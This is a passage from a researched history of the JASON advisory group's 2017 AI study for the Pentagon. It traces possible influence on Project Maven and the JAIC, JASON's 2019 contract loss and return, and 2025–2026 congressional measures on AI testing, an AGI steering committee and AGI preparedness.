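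Some of the resemblance between the board's advice and JASON's may come from people who spoke to both. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation briefed the board in February 2015 and JASON in June 2016. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory and Marc Steinberg of the Office of Naval Research served as government advisers to the board and then briefed JASON. An idea that appears in both studies could have reached the Pentagon without JASON, and JASON could have picked it up from someone already working for the government.

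The JAIC has a different precursor. In October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, another group of outside advisers, called for "a centralized, focused, well-resourced organization" for applied research in AI and machine learning. GovAI's *JAIC* describes the new center as carrying out that idea. This link is also inferred from resemblance, and the JAIC focused more on putting AI into use than on research. But the Innovation Board had at least asked for a central organization, while JASON had asked only for central resources.

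The people involved in Maven had their own reasons for acting. Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a history of Maven in 2026, told the Carnegie Endowment that Work wanted autonomy and automation that would let the United States act faster than a rival of similar strength could think. The deaths of American troops and the prospect of war with a China equipped with AI drove Cukor, according to *Project Maven* (2026), the University of Oxford's notice for a talk by Manson. Lawfare's review of her book cautioned that leaders of military projects generally try to control information about their work, so Manson may sometimes have received a curated view. Still, the need to deal with all that video gave the Pentagon a practical reason to start Maven, with or without advice from scientists.

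Commercial progress in AI made Project Maven feasible. MIT Lincoln Laboratory cited an estimate that companies were investing about $30 billion a year in AI research and development, far more than the defense, intelligence and homeland security agencies. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple and IBM dominated this spending in the United States. Officials could see image recognition working in commercial products without learning of it from JASON. Commercial progress better explains why the Pentagon could attempt Maven in 2017 than why it began with drone video.

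China's national AI plan came out in July 2017, three months after Work's memorandum, so it cannot have caused Maven, but it could have added to the pressure for the JAIC and the strategy. After the JAIC was created, Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research group CNA, told Breaking Defense that China was approaching AI the way the United States had approached going to the moon in the 1960s.

Congress requested the RAND study in the 2019 defense authorization act, which became law in August 2018. By then Patrick Shanahan had already created the JAIC and approved the classified strategy. Lawmakers were working on the bill that spring, so it may have encouraged him to take those steps, but the act cannot have required them.

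### Basic research and AGI

JASON's advice was most likely to influence the research budget. In January 2017 a DoD spokesperson told Motherboard that officials consider JASON reports when deciding on research investments, and the office that commissioned the AI study was responsible for such decisions. David Han, who arranged the briefings for JASON, was that office's associate director for basic research in machine intelligence and robotics, so he was better placed than anyone on the Maven team to act on advice about basic research.

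DoD's promise of stable academic funding fits JASON's first recommendation. The department said it would increase investment through DARPA, IARPA and the armed services' research laboratories to encourage leading academics to stay in teaching and work on long-term defense problems. JASON had not warned about losing teachers to industry, so DoD probably also had other reasons for the promise. The strategy summary gives no budget for this research, so it does not show whether spending rose after JASON's advice.

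DoD also described AI Next, a DARPA research campaign that aimed to turn computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving". The word "partners" fits JASON's preference for AI that helps people. But the sponsor had also wanted to move beyond specialized tools when it asked JASON about AGI, so the campaign could reflect either JASON's advice or the ambition JASON had tried to restrain.

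The advice to keep AGI spending modest is the hardest to trace. The military had some interest in AGI, since Steven Rogers of the Air Force Research Laboratory had briefed JASON on "The QuEST for Artificial General Intelligence". It would be strong evidence of influence if the research office had planned a large AGI program and dropped it after reading the report. But if the office had never planned to spend much, its budget would look the same whether or not it followed JASON's advice.

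## What became of JASON and its advice, 2019 to 2026

### The Pentagon drops JASON

The Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had commissioned the AI study, stopped sponsoring JASON about two years after the study came out. The decision became public on 9 April 2019, at a hearing of the House subcommittee on strategic forces. The chairman, Tennessee Democrat Jim Cooper, asked Lisa Gordon-Hagerty whether she knew that the Pentagon had "summarily terminated" JASON's contract. Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, and JASON was working on studies for her agency. She replied that she had asked her staff to find out more, and she praised JASON's reports and its members' knowledge, according to Defense News (2019).

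An official told Aftergood that the Pentagon had begun arranging a new five-year contract in November 2018, had asked for bids and had planned to announce the winner in mid-March. The official said the Pentagon canceled the competition on 28 March, days before the old contract expired, but did not know why. The research and engineering office refused to discuss the matter.

The Pentagon's contracting officer told MITRE, which managed JASON, in the cancellation letter that the research and engineering office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare. A new umbrella contract therefore did "not make economic sense at this time" (Hilton, 2019, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011*).

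This explanation is weak because other agencies could also use the umbrella contract. Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) reported that they could order and pay for about 15 studies a year through it. In late 2020 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributed the decision to Mike Griffin, the former under secretary for research and engineering, but gave no motive. Neither Hilton nor Aftergood's official linked the decision to the AI study. Aftergood saw it as part of a wider retreat from independent advice, since the Navy had recently closed its research advisory committee.

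### JASON's return and its status in 2026

Within weeks, the NNSA gave JASON a short-term contract to keep it going until the end of January 2020, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). The NNSA signed a $12 million contract with MITRE that June, with a completion date of March 2021, according to Federal Compass' *89233219DNA000001*.

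Members of Congress from both parties and both chambers objected in a letter of 3 May, warning that the Pentagon and other agencies could lose "sober and sound advice" (Aftergood 2019, *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs*). Congress later directed DoD to consult JASON "on an ongoing basis", including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". DoD still requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021, so the House added $3 million for JASON's overhead, according to FAS.

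DoD resumed sponsoring JASON in February 2021 under a new umbrella contract with MITRE, the only bidder. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, lists a ceiling of $47.0 million. The Pentagon's announcement named the acquisition and sustainment office as the customer, but the database attributes the award to the research and engineering office, which had dropped JASON in 2019. The contract description's examples of study topics include plutonium aging, pulsed power, space architecture and unconventional sensors. AI is not among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive.

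The Pentagon extended this contract to 27 August 2026 and, in May, began looking for an organization to manage JASON afterward. It invited only federally funded research centers and university-affiliated ones, citing the need for unbiased research. The notice, HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, put JASON's membership at about 70 scholars, roughly double the number Finkbeiner gave for 2011. The Pentagon had also ordered another year of management support from MITRE, worth up to $7.0 million and running to 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026), so JASON should still have had a manager in December 2026 regardless of the May notice's outcome.

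In 2026 the Pentagon merged two other advisory groups, the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board, which had anticipated parts of Maven and the JAIC, into a Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. That May, MITRE (2026) announced that its fellow emeritus John Betz, a specialist in satellite navigation, had joined the new board.

Unlike such boards, JASON still chooses its own members. FAS argued in 2020 that this kept an administration from filling JASON with political allies, as FAS accused the first Trump administration of doing with the Defense Business Board.

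### AI engineering after 2019

JASON had urged DoD to support AI engineering as a discipline. The Defense Innovation Board gave the department similar advice in October 2019, when it also proposed that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. DoD adopted these five principles in February 2020. The Pentagon-funded Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has since made AI engineering one of its fields of research.

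This is the closest later match to JASON's advice, but as with the 2018 strategy, the resemblance does not show that JASON was the source.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual law that sets defense policy, requires a team under DoD's chief AI officer to assess major AI systems by 2028. The team must first write a department-wide framework covering performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with the ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Congress evidently thought that DoD still lacked a common way to do verification and validation, almost nine years after JASON called them immature.

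Section 1534 of the same act resembles JASON's call for central computing resources. It requires a task force to develop "sandboxes", isolated computing environments in which DoD can train and experiment with AI. JASON had wanted such resources to serve researchers outside the department as well.

JASON saw weak testing as an obstacle to using AI in the military, but Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, has treated some of the testing process itself as an obstacle. He listed "test and evaluation", along with data sharing and contracting, among the areas where barriers were slowing AI down, and said that the department was "blowing up these barriers". According to Air University, he set up a team in the research and engineering office with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The team could therefore waive the department's own testing rules, but not the framework that Congress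 ordered.

### The steering committee on advanced AI

JASON had advised DoD to keep its AGI research modest. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds proposed that the department set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", in U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). That December, House and Senate negotiators put a version of his proposal into the compromise defense bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported. The committee was by then called the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". The bill became law on 18 December.

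The final text is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the department's deputy secretary are to lead the committee together. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and the chief AI officer. Congress gave them six jobs:

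- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- analyze where the technology is heading, including frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing and uses of cognitive science
- assess how adversaries may use AI and whether they are pursuing AGI
- analyze how putting advanced AI into DoD's networks could affect future commanders
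- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with limits that preserve human decision-making and let people override the machines
- analyze the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defenses against it

The secretary had until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report on the committee's findings by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The provision expires on 31 December 2027. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline, as there seem to be no public reports that the committee had formed by early December 2026.

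The section authorizes no money for AGI research, so it does not contradict JASON's advice on spending. DoD could obey Congress and still fund very little AGI research. But Congress disagreed with JASON about AGI's importance. JASON had considered AGI at most a small part of AI's relevance to defense, while Congress asked some of the department's most senior people to plan for it. As Lawfare pointed out, the act does not define AGI, so these officials will have to define it themselves.

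### The June 2026 amendment

Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, went further in an amendment to the House's defense bill for fiscal 2027. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated 16 June, would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer. It would define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offense, persuasion, research and self-improvement.

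Under the amendment, DoD would run war games on crises that AGI might cause and write plans for responding to them. It would also monitor China's progress. To stop rivals from stealing the weights (the learned parameters) of advanced systems, it would work out protections, possibly based on the Department of Energy's methods for protecting nuclear secrets. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Every general and admiral would take a course on the prospects for AGI and the problems of keeping AI under control.

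In one item of the amendment, Harrigan wanted the department to assess the value of "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI or other highly advanced AI. The amendment would not fund such a project, but this item departs further from JASON's 2017 advice than anything in the 2025 act, because that advice would have given DoD little reason to consider one.

The House Rules Committee listed the amendment as No. 153 in July, and the House adopted it by voice vote in a package of 54, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The vote is poor evidence that most members had a view on AGI. The list's one-line summary of the amendment mentioned tracking Chinese AI and countering adversaries' AI, but not AGI. The amendment still had to survive negotiations with the Senate. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the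 authorization act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that Congress had not finished it.

Meanwhile the administration changed its vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 the White House presented an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with industry, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). In November the Pentagon gave the name "Super Intelligence Office" to its chief AI office, which had absorbed the JAIC in 2022. The department said the office's mission had not changed and existing programs would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

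The government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and the new name is open to the same complaint that JASON made about "autonomous weapons". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

### How JASON's forecasts have fared

JASON was mostly right about AI as it stood in 2016. Progress came domain by domain, deep networks generally needed large labeled data sets, and the methods for verifying them were immature. But some of these descriptions quickly went out of date. Large language models are trained mostly on unlabeled text, and a single model can write software, discuss a photograph and answer questions about law or medicine.

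Several of JASON's expectations have held up. JASON thought deep-learning systems might one day discuss the report's picture of the street musician, and current models can discuss such pictures. It also warned that only large organizations could afford cutting-edge research. Harrigan's amendment rests on the same assumption, since it would have DoD coordinate with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters in a crisis.

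JASON also expected AI's successes to keep shifting the boundary between AI and AGI. Its definition of AGI covered every human task. Lawfare describes AGI as AI that could automate most of today's jobs that require human thinking, and Harrigan's definition requires expert performance in many domains but not all. A system could meet Harrigan's definition but not JASON's, so people who disagree about whether AGI is close may partly be disagreeing about what the term means.

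The forecast for military vehicles is harder to judge. JASON expected autonomous ground vehicles to need at least a decade of challenging work, until 2026 or later. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in some American cities, but city streets are the kind of benign environment that JASON contrasted with military driving.

JASON's forecast about the "ilities" was half right. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large network works from its parameters, and Congress was still ordering basic testing standards in December 2025. But JASON also thought this weakness might be a roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems. The weakness did not stop DoD from adopting AI in general, as Maven soon showed, and Hegseth later chose to speed up adoption before anyone had solved the problem.

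JASON's weakest judgment was to treat the small size of AGI research as a reason to discount dire predictions about AGI. It told DoD to follow the fast-moving field of deep learning and to fund the small field of AGI research modestly, but the general-purpose models of the 2020s came from deep learning. Generality alone does not make these models AGI by JASON's definition, but they show that its separation of the two fields was a poor guide to what came next.

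JASON's advice on spending looks better than the reasoning behind it. Private companies paid for most of the work on general-purpose models, so the Pentagon probably lost little by not running a large AGI program. JASON also advised having knowledgeable staff follow the fastest-moving areas. Staff doing so would have alerted the department to these models as they appeared.

It is debatable whether DoD should now give AGI so much attention. Rounds and Harrigan evidently thought it close enough to plan for, though neither the 2025 act nor the amendment gives a date for its arrival. Planning takes little effort compared with the harm a surprise could do, and it takes time to secure model weights or train staff. However, experts who find "super intelligence" an inaccurate name have reason to worry that it will draw attention away from the limits of the systems DoD already has. Oddly, Congress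 made the report on future AI due in January 2027 but gave the department until 2028 to assess the major AI systems it already uses.
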